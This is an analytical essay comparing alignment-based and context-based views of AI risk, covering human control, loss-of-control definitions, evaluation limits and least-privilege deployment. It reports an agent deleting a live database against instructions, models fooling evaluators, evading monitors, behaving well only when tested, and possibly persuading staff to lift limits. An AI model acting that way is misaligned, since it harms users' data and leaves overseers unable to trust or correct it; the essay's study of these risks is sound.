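With the better-aligned agent, the company could do without reviewers and be no worse off, which illustrates the alignment view's case for autonomy. A company has to pay for oversight of every new batch of actions, but it can copy a well-aligned model at almost no cost. However, a reviewer can block a deletion without knowing why the agent attempted it.

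The trade fails when whatever makes a system misaligned also defeats the people or tools observing it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has a hidden aim. If it does, one in 1,000 of its actions is harmful and the checks miss every harmful one, which costs $500,000 a month. The expected monthly loss is then 0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $500,000, or $9,950. Making the checks ten times better at catching ordinary errors reduces this only to $5,495. Even if the checks caught every ordinary error, the hidden aim would still account for an expected loss of $5,000. Reducing the rate of ordinary errors can't bring the loss below that amount either. To do so, the company would have to make the hidden aim less likely, or find a check that works regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

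Alignment and oversight can fail together because developers use human judgments both to train models and to check them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. A gap in the evaluators' knowledge both caused this fault and kept them from noticing it. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviors that the feedback mistakenly rewards. Penalizing attempts to evade oversight reduces them but does not eliminate them, and it can lead systems to produce outputs that the monitor misses.

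AI systems could oversee other AI systems, so that oversight isn't limited by a person's speed or expertise. This helps only to the extent that the overseer doesn't share the fault it is meant to catch, and a copy of the same model might. Bengio and colleagues mention that non-agentic AI, of the kind *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes, could add a layer of protection around agents that people don't trust. The expected-loss figures suggest that even a mediocre monitor of this kind could be worth a lot. In the example, a check that catches half of the harm a hidden aim produces, and nothing else, would save $2,500 a month.

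### Control with nobody watching

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what people need in order to control a system that acts without them. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people endorsed it before anyone had defined it precisely. The two philosophers start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger, but fails the first condition because the phobia makes their behavior unresponsive to those reasons. A brainwashed person fails the second because the reasons they respond to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van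 den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the system and the people around it.

They call their first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. It must also be one that would have responded differently if those reasons or facts had been different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their example is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did very well, but by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so its accuracy on the original photos did not show that it was tracking the animals.

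Their other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore find a responsibility gap when programmers know a system's limits but think its use is someone else's business, while users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

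Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. For example, a program that pays a small firm's invoices overnight could meet both while the firm's accountant is asleep. It pays invoices that match an order, holds anything unusual until morning, and stops paying a supplier as soon as the accountant marks a bill as disputed. She chose the program, knows what kinds of mistakes it makes, and accepts that she answers for them. Hiring someone to sit up and click "approve" by reflex on every payment would put a person in the loop but add hardly any control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point with the example of a person who pushes a button whenever a light goes on.

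The PocketOS case looks worse by this standard. The deletion didn't reflect anyone's reasons, so tracking failed. Tracing probably failed too. Crane was responsible for the firm's data but didn't know how much access the token gave, while Railway's engineers were in a position to know but may not have thought they were responsible for a customer's agent.

Designers can also satisfy the tracking condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. This is sensible, but it makes human control depend partly on where people use the system, and defenders of the context view would cite the example as support for their position.

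A tracking requirement also has to specify which reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft or schedule this meeting, and distal reasons, which are broader and further from the action. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, an assistant might accept every meeting a student agrees to and leave her no time for her thesis, even though the thesis is why she wanted an assistant. She approved every action, so a reviewer reading the approval log would find nothing wrong.

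### Whose control is lost, and over what

People who hold this view fear a loss of control above all, so they need to define it. The main definitions disagree about what counts as a loss of control and, to some extent, about how bad it has to be.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, noted that this left unclear whether a very costly recovery would still count. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues resolved this by including cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on that distinction, because emergency planning is useful when control can be regained but may be pointless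 when it cannot. It adds that a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction and could instead leave humanity marginalized forever. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the "no clear path" wording.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets a much lower bar for loss of control. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the Code covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources. The bar is low largely because of the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues argue that, by this definition, loss of control may already be happening, for instance when a model cheats on a test or a coding agent wipes a database after its user has told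 it to change nothing. Neither case comes close to meeting the definition in the 2025 safety report, because people easily regained control.

Chin and colleagues object that writers on the subject seldom say what control is in the first place. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever people do. Being in control requires four things:

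- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
- goals that fit together well enough across the people and systems involved.

AI can damage each of these without taking control of anything. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with fake evidence made by AI, where judges lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts without any machine gaining it. They also insist that control is relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so someone can lose it in one respect and keep it in another.

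| Definition | Whose control | Over what | Whether control can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Anyone's | General-purpose AI systems | No clear path |
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's | General-purpose AI systems | At extreme cost or never |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans' | Directing, modifying or shutting down a model | Not specified |
| Chin and colleagues | Any person or group that sets goals | Achieving those goals | Often, at least in part |

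The approaches classify the PocketOS incident differently. Under the Code, it was arguably a loss of control, because the agent was not reliably under its user's direction. Neither safety report supports that classification. Under Chin and colleagues' approach, the firm lost control of one goal, keeping its customers' records available, for more than 30 hours, and the loss would have been the same if an engineer had typed the command. That is a reasonable description of the incident, but it makes loss of control so common that the term no longer identifies a danger specific to AI. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

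Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. Deviations cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and judged only 12 concrete enough to put an economic figure on. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

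They plot the 12 scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they use the same economic estimate for both. The plot therefore can't show harm that is severe but easy to stop, or mild but impossible to stop. The mild but unstoppable case is important for the alignment view because a system that nobody can correct might do little damage for years.

Loss of control can happen without a misaligned system. The Singapore Consensus notes that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly agentic AI. The system would be doing what the person who released it intended, while everyone else lost control. Bengio and colleagues also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer run their own affairs. Each system might still do exactly what its user asked.

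### Measuring alignment

To sort systems by alignment, a regulator would first have to measure it. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behavior, so more tests with the coin in its usual place could not have revealed which goal the agent had learned. The researchers found out because they knew to move the coin, but nobody has a list of everything that would need changing to test a general-purpose model.

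Tests are even less informative if a misaligned model behaves well during them. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance a new model is seriously misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. Now suppose the misaligned model can often detect that it is being tested and passes 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance only to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%, so the developer learns almost nothing. Amodei concedes that problems from training could stay hidden in this way.

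The measurements that companies describe are narrower than alignment. Chin and colleagues report that xAI's safety policy covers worrying tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. Under its 2026 policy, Meta looks for enabling capabilities, including awareness of evaluations and monitors, and Naver reviews its models' capabilities whenever performance improves substantially. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also test whether models pursue goals that conflict with their developers' intentions while concealing the conflict. These tests give useful warnings, but a capability test shows only what a model could do, and a low deception score shows only that the model seldom deceived under that test's conditions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet show how today's tendencies would carry over to more capable systems. They also find it difficult to say how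 likely a model must be to undermine control before safeguards should become mandatory.

Defenders of the alignment view can accept all this and deny that it counts against them. Cracks inside an aircraft wing are hard to see, but they can still bring down a plane. If alignment determines whether a powerful system is dangerous, the difficulty of measuring it is a reason for more research and caution, and it would be a mistake to classify systems by something easier to measure instead. To measure alignment better, some researchers examine the internal components of models for signs of trouble, a field known as interpretability, and others monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers are also working on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is unlikely to subvert the measures controlling it.

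This reply is convincing about what causes the danger but much less convincing about regulation. An aircraft inspector has instruments that find most cracks and a standard for how large a crack may be, but nobody has comparable instruments or a standard for the aims of a general-purpose model. Until they exist, holders of this view have to rely on oversight, and they cannot be sure how well it would work if alignment failed in the way they fear most.

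### Whose intentions count

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These groups often want different things. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. The customers presumably didn't object to its aims. A system can't be aligned with both sides of such a conflict, so calling it "aligned" is not very informative unless the description specifies with whom.

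Defenders can reply that the label is meaningful but incomplete, so anyone who assesses alignment should say whose intentions they mean. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control in a similar way. Their definition requires only that the reasons a system responds to be human, and they leave each field to settle which people and which reasons matter. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that society has set, even if its owner would prefer otherwise. They also admit that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose. Harm caused by people who fully control a system is then a separate problem, and aligning the system to those people would make it worse.

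That answer works well for cars, because legislatures have already settled most disagreements about how cars should be driven. It is less useful for a model that serves millions of people who disagree about politics and religion. Somebody has to choose whose reasons the model will track, and getting the technology to work does not determine who should make that choice.

Another difficulty is that a system may do harm without any wrong aim. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from pure malfunctions, which they argue might occasionally occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A defender of the view could count malfunctions as misalignment because nobody intended them, and the broad definition in Bengio and colleagues allows this. But almost any accident would then be an alignment failure by definition, and calling it one would not help an investigator explain it. The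 narrower claim that the worst outcomes would come from capable systems pursuing wrong aims is more informative, because it could turn out to be false. Stix and colleagues consider the role of capabilities and propensities too poorly understood to base today's precautions on, and focus their practical advice on what a system is used for, what it can reach and what it has permission to do.

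## The view that risk depends on where and how a system is used

Stix and colleagues look at a system's surroundings because they think nobody yet understands the systems themselves well enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more radical reason in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on their website AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. Even a perfect understanding of the model would not help, because the facts that make a request harmful usually lie outside the model.

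Phishing is their main example. A phishing email may read like an ordinary work email, telling an employee that a deadline is close and asking her to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A marketing department could send the model the same request, so a developer who wanted to stop a model from writing any phishing emails would have to stop it from writing all emails, including legitimate ones.

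Probability makes the point exact. If attackers and honest users send the same requests in the same proportions, then for any request x

**P(harmful | x) = P(harmful)**

and reading the request tells the model nothing. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher. A filter that sees only the wording and blocks 90% of the phishers also blocks 90% of everyone else, so it turns away 999 honest requests for every phishing request it stops.

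Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a completely honest model for accurate news summaries, then add the misleading framing. On bioweapons, they argue that the hard steps are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result, and that most questions a terrorist would ask are about general biology. They were judging the models of 2024. How much a model helps with those steps is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each generation.

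The argument that risk depends on context is weaker when a request itself shows harmful intent, as when a user asks for a program that locks a hospital's files and displays a ransom note. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudes anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reasonable tradeoff, though refusing to write any emails would be absurd. So a safeguard inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks the deciding fact, if refusing innocent requests does little harm.

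They expect more from watching accounts over time, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together. If each request from an account is of a kind that malicious users send 1.1 times as often as honest ones, a single request is very weak evidence that the account is malicious. After 100 such requests, the combined ratio is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, this raises the chance that the account is malicious from 0.01% to about 58%. Real requests are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller. A company can monitor accounts this way only while the model runs on its own servers, and in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found that developers had published too little to show how well it worked.

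The essay is mainly about misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The PocketOS case shows why. A model that writes a phishing email cannot inspect the link's destination, but the agent that deleted the database guessed when it could have checked whether the storage volume served the live system, or asked. An agent with tools can look up some of the missing context, and a better model would do so.

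### Control outside the model

Giving a model enough context to judge a user's intentions well would require extensive access to that person's data, which an attacker could then steal by tricking the model. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay extends their view from misuse to accidents and misalignment. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the term does not rule out enormous effects.

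Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. More capable systems could gain more power, and enough power could lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would have the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this approach will work and want to limit the power that systems have.

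They consider two popular methods too narrow. They argue that relying on alignment leaves every safety decision to the AI while it operates. Requiring a person to approve every action, they argue, loses most of the benefit of automation, so the person ends up approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They list methods between these extremes that engineers already use for other systems. The last column of the table below applies these methods to PocketOS.

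| Method | How it works | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | People assess the system before deployment and at intervals | Could have found the all-powerful token |
| Least privilege | The system gets only the access its task needs | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Fail-safe | On a malfunction, the system goes to a safe state | Could have stopped the agent at the credential error |
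| Monitoring | People step in when behavior departs from what they expect | Little, since the deletion took nine seconds |
| Circuit breaker | Operations stop when a measure crosses a set limit | Little, since one command did the damage |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system has changed | Would have made the deletion a minor nuisance |

The measures in the two rows with little effect work only if harm builds up slowly enough for a person or an automated counter to detect it. Least privilege and reversibility work at any speed, so they protect better against a fast agent. But they require engineers to know in advance which access is dangerous and which actions must be reversible.

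Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter, as further observations settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the earth. They are doubtful because organizations give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has worked reliably in less critical ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

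This account fits a hospital buying equipment better than it fits PocketOS, where nobody decided to trust the agent with the live database. A system that recognizes when people are testing it could also pass the early trials even if it is unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that AI also improves the detection of deception, and that defenders can examine a system's internals. They may be right, but their reply relies on studying models, which their approach was supposed to make less necessary.

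The essay also leaves out military AI, and its case for optimism about control depends partly on a prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, an agent could get past many of the safeguards in the table by persuading people to lift them.

### Three things to check before deployment

Stix and colleagues turn the context view into a procedure they call a playbook. It covers the deployment context and the system's affordances and permissions.

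How an AI system is used matters as much as its environment. A system that transcribes archived documents for an army and one that helps select targets share an environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Proponents of this view call a context high-stakes when a malfunction would do severe harm and features such as complexity or a lack of time make it likely to spread faster than people can react. Their candidates are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The first step is to decide whether a planned use is in a high-stakes context, and the second is to look for ways that a failure could cascade into other systems. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

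For each affordance, the deployer asks whether the task needs it, then considers every action it would make possible and restricts it accordingly. For example, the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could let a system give itself more computing power or authority. The deployer should grant the fewest permissions the task allows and weigh the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of human oversight. Both lists end with a warning that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.

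The server agent from the earlier examples is probably not in a high-stakes context if its servers hold a hairdresser's booking page, but it is if they hold a hospital's medication records. The company should also find out whether other systems log in through these servers, since an outage would then spread. The agent needs affordances for reading logs and restarting programs, but probably not for sending email or opening cloud accounts. Permissions are harder, because old log files fill up disks and somebody has to delete them. A sensible rule would let the agent delete logs more than 30 days old and nothing else.

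Some invented figures show how much that rule could save. Suppose that of every ten harmful actions the agent takes, two delete data the company needs, at $240,000 each, and the other eight cost $2,500 each, for an average of $50,000. With one harmful action a month and checks that miss a tenth of them, the expected loss is $5,000 a month. If the rule prevents the bad deletions, the expected loss falls to $200 a month (0.8 × 0.1 × $2,500), with no change to the model.

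The reduction is so large because the harm came mostly from one kind of action that the task hardly needed. When the task itself is the dangerous action, as with an agent that moves money between accounts, a permission rule can limit the amounts but can't remove the risk.

Stix and colleagues give several reasons for starting with these external factors. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and tendencies a system would need to cause a loss of control. They also disagree about what these consist of, for instance whether a system that spreads on its own must be able to copy itself. Nor do they know at what level a capability becomes dangerous, and the thresholds companies have set measure different things. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's is whether AI has substantially sped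 up AI progress. Several moderate capabilities might also combine into a dangerous one, which separate thresholds would miss.

Stix and colleagues write that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal if people knew enough to use it, and they describe their own as complementary. Their framework does not imply that context causes the danger, so someone who thinks misalignment is the whole problem could still adopt every step. That makes their position easier to accept than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

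They also expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever wider access, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a single trigger could cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a pure malfunction, and nobody can rule out a malfunction in advance. If so, solving alignment would not make the access safe, and people would have to keep limits and emergency plans in place indefinitely. The argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities. It is convincing for a blackout or a market crash but weaker for a permanent loss of control, because a system that merely breaks has no reason to resist repair, and lasting harm would have to come from damage that people can't reverse.

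### What tests of a model leave out

Anthropic, which makes the model in the PocketOS case, describes agents in a way that fits the context view. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four layers. The model supplies the intelligence, and the harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works under. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach there. An agent asked to file a company's travel receipts could read them without tools but couldn't submit them, and the harness might require it to flag anything over $100.

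Anthropic warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email in the user's inbox. An agent with more tools can do more damage if the attack succeeds. Anthropic says that even its combined defenses are not a guarantee, and it asks customers to choose tools, data and permissions carefully. It has a commercial interest in sharing responsibility with customers, but its distinction between harness, tool and environment fits the PocketOS case well. The rules against destructive commands belonged to the harness, Railway's API was the tool, and the stray token was in the environment.

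If behavior depends on four layers, a test of one of them can't predict it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, set out this argument formally. They write

**B = f(M, S, C)**

where B is the behavior of the deployed system, M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, which includes the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight. They imagine two clinics that use an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics get different behavior from the same M, so no test of M alone could tell them apart.

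Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, to find out what they measure. Two trained coders from outside the team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on how fully it measures each of eight aspects of how a system works with its users, such as whether the system clarifies vague requests. They did not assess how well models do on the benchmarks. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

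None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by pointing out its uncertain parts. One gave partial credit for letting users steer how the model reaches an answer, and the rest gave none. Four of the benchmarks tested interaction in some depth, but each covered a different part of it. Using data from real conversations didn't help much by itself. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million logged chats but still scores single responses against a checklist.

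An audit like this shows that tests leave something out, but not that it matters. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ran three models with four kinds of scaffolding, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that asked the model to help users verify its answers. Coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding had produced each one. With the verification prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check answers rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.33 under all four. Llama-4-Scout responded weakly to the scaffolding and did best as a plain chatbot.

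These results support the paper's title, but they are a problem for anyone who would assess risk by context instead of by model. The same scaffolding transformed one model's behavior and had no effect on another's, so a company that knew only its scaffolding couldn't have predicted the behavior either. Leaving M out of the equation is as bad as leaving out S or C. The experiment is also only indirectly related to the harms in dispute. It scored whether the text offered help with checking, but didn't measure whether users then caught more errors or test whether scaffolding restrains an agent that is pursuing a wrong aim.

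Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. The most practical is that tests of models are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, while every deployment is different. They agree that comparability matters and propose shared standard scaffolds. Developers would then report a profile of results and state which configurations it covers. Another objection is that companies already track their deployed products. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, but not necessarily whether users can rely on it.

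A safety test can go out of date even when the user has changed nothing, and outsiders may not know which model they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 conference paper, found that public documentation does not consistently identify the version a developer tested, the version it now serves, or the changes that would call for new tests. In small probes, behavior differed between providers of the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages, and over 30 days of asking the same questions. Without version records, the researchers couldn't tell what had caused the differences.

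### Where the model still matters

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) is a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay. O'Keefe agrees with many of the essay's points but objects to the blanket claim in its title. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment context, and that deciding which takes skill and care. He uses "safety is a model property" to mean only that intervening on the model is sometimes worthwhile.

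This position is probably right. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is useful, so part of the disagreement is only about a headline. They would still put most defenses against misuse outside the model by default, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. A product's design can matter in every setting, as a plane's structure does wherever it flies. Similarly, a law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology notes that criminals can misuse planes and drugs, yet societies have elaborate rules to make them safe in ordinary use.

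The context view is most convincing when the system around a model allows very few outputs. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of an app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model is, and whatever its goals, the worst it can do is give the wrong answer. In the notation of Vishwarupe and colleagues, f(M, S, C) is one of two harmless results for every possible M. This is a stronger guarantee than any test of the model could give, provided the model has no other way to affect the world.

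Hardly anyone wants to buy such a system, though. A useful server agent can issue thousands of different commands and chain them together. As people allow more outputs because they are useful, safety depends more on which ones the model picks, which is a property of the model. The deployment context limits how much harm is possible, and the model largely determines how often something close to the worst case happens. If the context allows severe enough harm, people will care a good deal about both.

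### Harm before release

Many proposed rules treat AI like any other product, which a company builds, evaluates, and then either releases or sends back for more work. Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) that this sequence fails for advanced AI because nobody can reliably evaluate the finished system, and because a dangerous system can do harm while people are still building or testing it.

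His examples of failed evaluation don't require a scheming machine. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognize the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there, because selection favored organisms that appeared slow in the test, whether or not they were slow elsewhere.

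Product rules prevent harm by giving a system influence only after it has proved safe. But in the argument for catastrophic risk, as Korzekwa presents it, an advanced system may seek influence nobody gave it, even from inside a laboratory. Unlike a car with a faulty brake line, which endangers the public only once it is on the road, a capable AI system might do so while still in training, by finding a security hole or persuading an employee to help it.

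Defenders of the context view can answer the objection about timing fairly well by pointing out that a laboratory is also a context. Stix and colleagues include AI research and development on their high-stakes list, so their questions about affordances and permissions apply to a training run as well as to a customer's server. This reply works as long as "deployment" covers every occasion on which someone runs the system. Rules that take effect only on release would still come too late.

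The reply doesn't help against a system that breaks its limits. A permission limits a system only if something enforces it, and at PocketOS nothing did. If a system can find such gaps faster than engineers close them, the limits on paper no longer describe what it can reach. How far people can rely on context therefore depends on how capable the system is compared with the barriers around it, which they can't judge without studying the system. Korzekwa does think product rules may well form part of a broader approach, especially early on.

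### Agents and copies without a fixed context

A general-purpose agent works in many contexts, so it is hard to say which one to examine. In one morning, an AI office assistant might read a manager's email, file her expenses, fix a spreadsheet and book a flight. Anthropic notes that the same agent handles different data, with different stakes, on a company laptop than on a personal phone. The same difficulty arises for laws that classify AI by its intended use.

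Least privilege offers little protection if the list of tasks is open-ended. Suppose the assistant does ten jobs and each needs three permissions of its own. If the company grants all 30 permanently, a mistake in any job can involve any of them. Permissions can also create risks in combination. Reading confidential files and sending email may each be safe, but together they allow a leak. With 30 permissions, there are 435 pairs to check, as well as larger combinations.

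The company can give the agent three permissions when a job starts and remove them when it ends. That restores a definite context for each job. But a person or program must decide what each job needs, and the assistant becomes less useful for the unexpected tasks that make people want a general-purpose agent. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing the precautions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, which for an assistant like this could be several times in a morning.

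Controlling how a model is used is harder once its weights have been copied. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model with any tools and permissions. Developers sometimes publish weights, and thieves might steal others. The developer's audits, account monitoring and tool restrictions don't apply to these copies.

Safeguards inside a model are copied along with it, but they may not last. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further training on a few examples, sometimes harmless ones, erased a model's guardrails. They argue that passing a set of tests before such an update can't guarantee alignment after it. Copied weights therefore don't support the alignment view, because the new owner can change what the model tries to do as well as where it runs.

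Narayanan and Kapoor address this situation in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from May 2026. They respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's emergent capabilities, which surprise even its developers, may justify unusual government powers over what companies release. In their view, restricting models would gain at most a few months, because models with public weights are only about that far behind the best closed ones. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was at least somewhat practical because bombs need enriched uranium, and they see no comparable bottleneck in AI. They would put the time and money into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, email filters catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not a customer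 used AI.

"Context" means something different here than in the playbook, where it is the setting in which a deployer runs a system and which the deployer can change. For a copied model, the context that matters is where the harm occurs, and the potential victims have to change it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and at real risk. They also concede that their argument about slow adoption isn't reassuring here, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new tool. Their historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. It outperformed unaided people years ago, anyone could download it, and it became a standard defensive tool. But defenders had time to learn to use it, and even a few months' delay could matter a lot to a hospital that has just learned what it needs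 to fix.

Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can judge how risky it is in the settings it allows, and can withdraw access if it was wrong. Once the weights are published, the model can be used in any setting, including ones nobody has thought of, so the developer has to estimate how much it would add, across all of them, to the harm people can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison, which they call marginal risk. In their 2024 essay, they reported that publicly available models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in making intimate images without consent. Marginal risk still depends on what tools and defenses already exist, but given those, it is a fact about the model that the developer needs to know before release.

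## Whether more autonomy means less human control

Mitchell and colleagues describe autonomy as control that users hand over to an agent, so users have less control over a more autonomous agent. If they are right, people can keep control of AI only by limiting how much it does alone. But if autonomy and human control can vary separately, a system could act alone most of the time and still leave people in charge. A law that capped autonomy would then forbid some safe systems along with the dangerous ones.

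### The ten levels of automation

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate the arms and sensors of remote vehicles with a computer's help. They ranked the possible arrangements from fully manual to fully automatic to lay out a designer's options. They did not expect a fully autonomous undersea robot any time soon. Later writers condensed their three-page table into ten lines.

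| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Makes every decision and acts on it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once approved | Approves first |
| 6 | Carries it out after a delay | Can veto it during the delay |
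| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Raising automation on this scale always lowers human control, because one number represents both. The US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted the same trade-off in its levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself in every situation.

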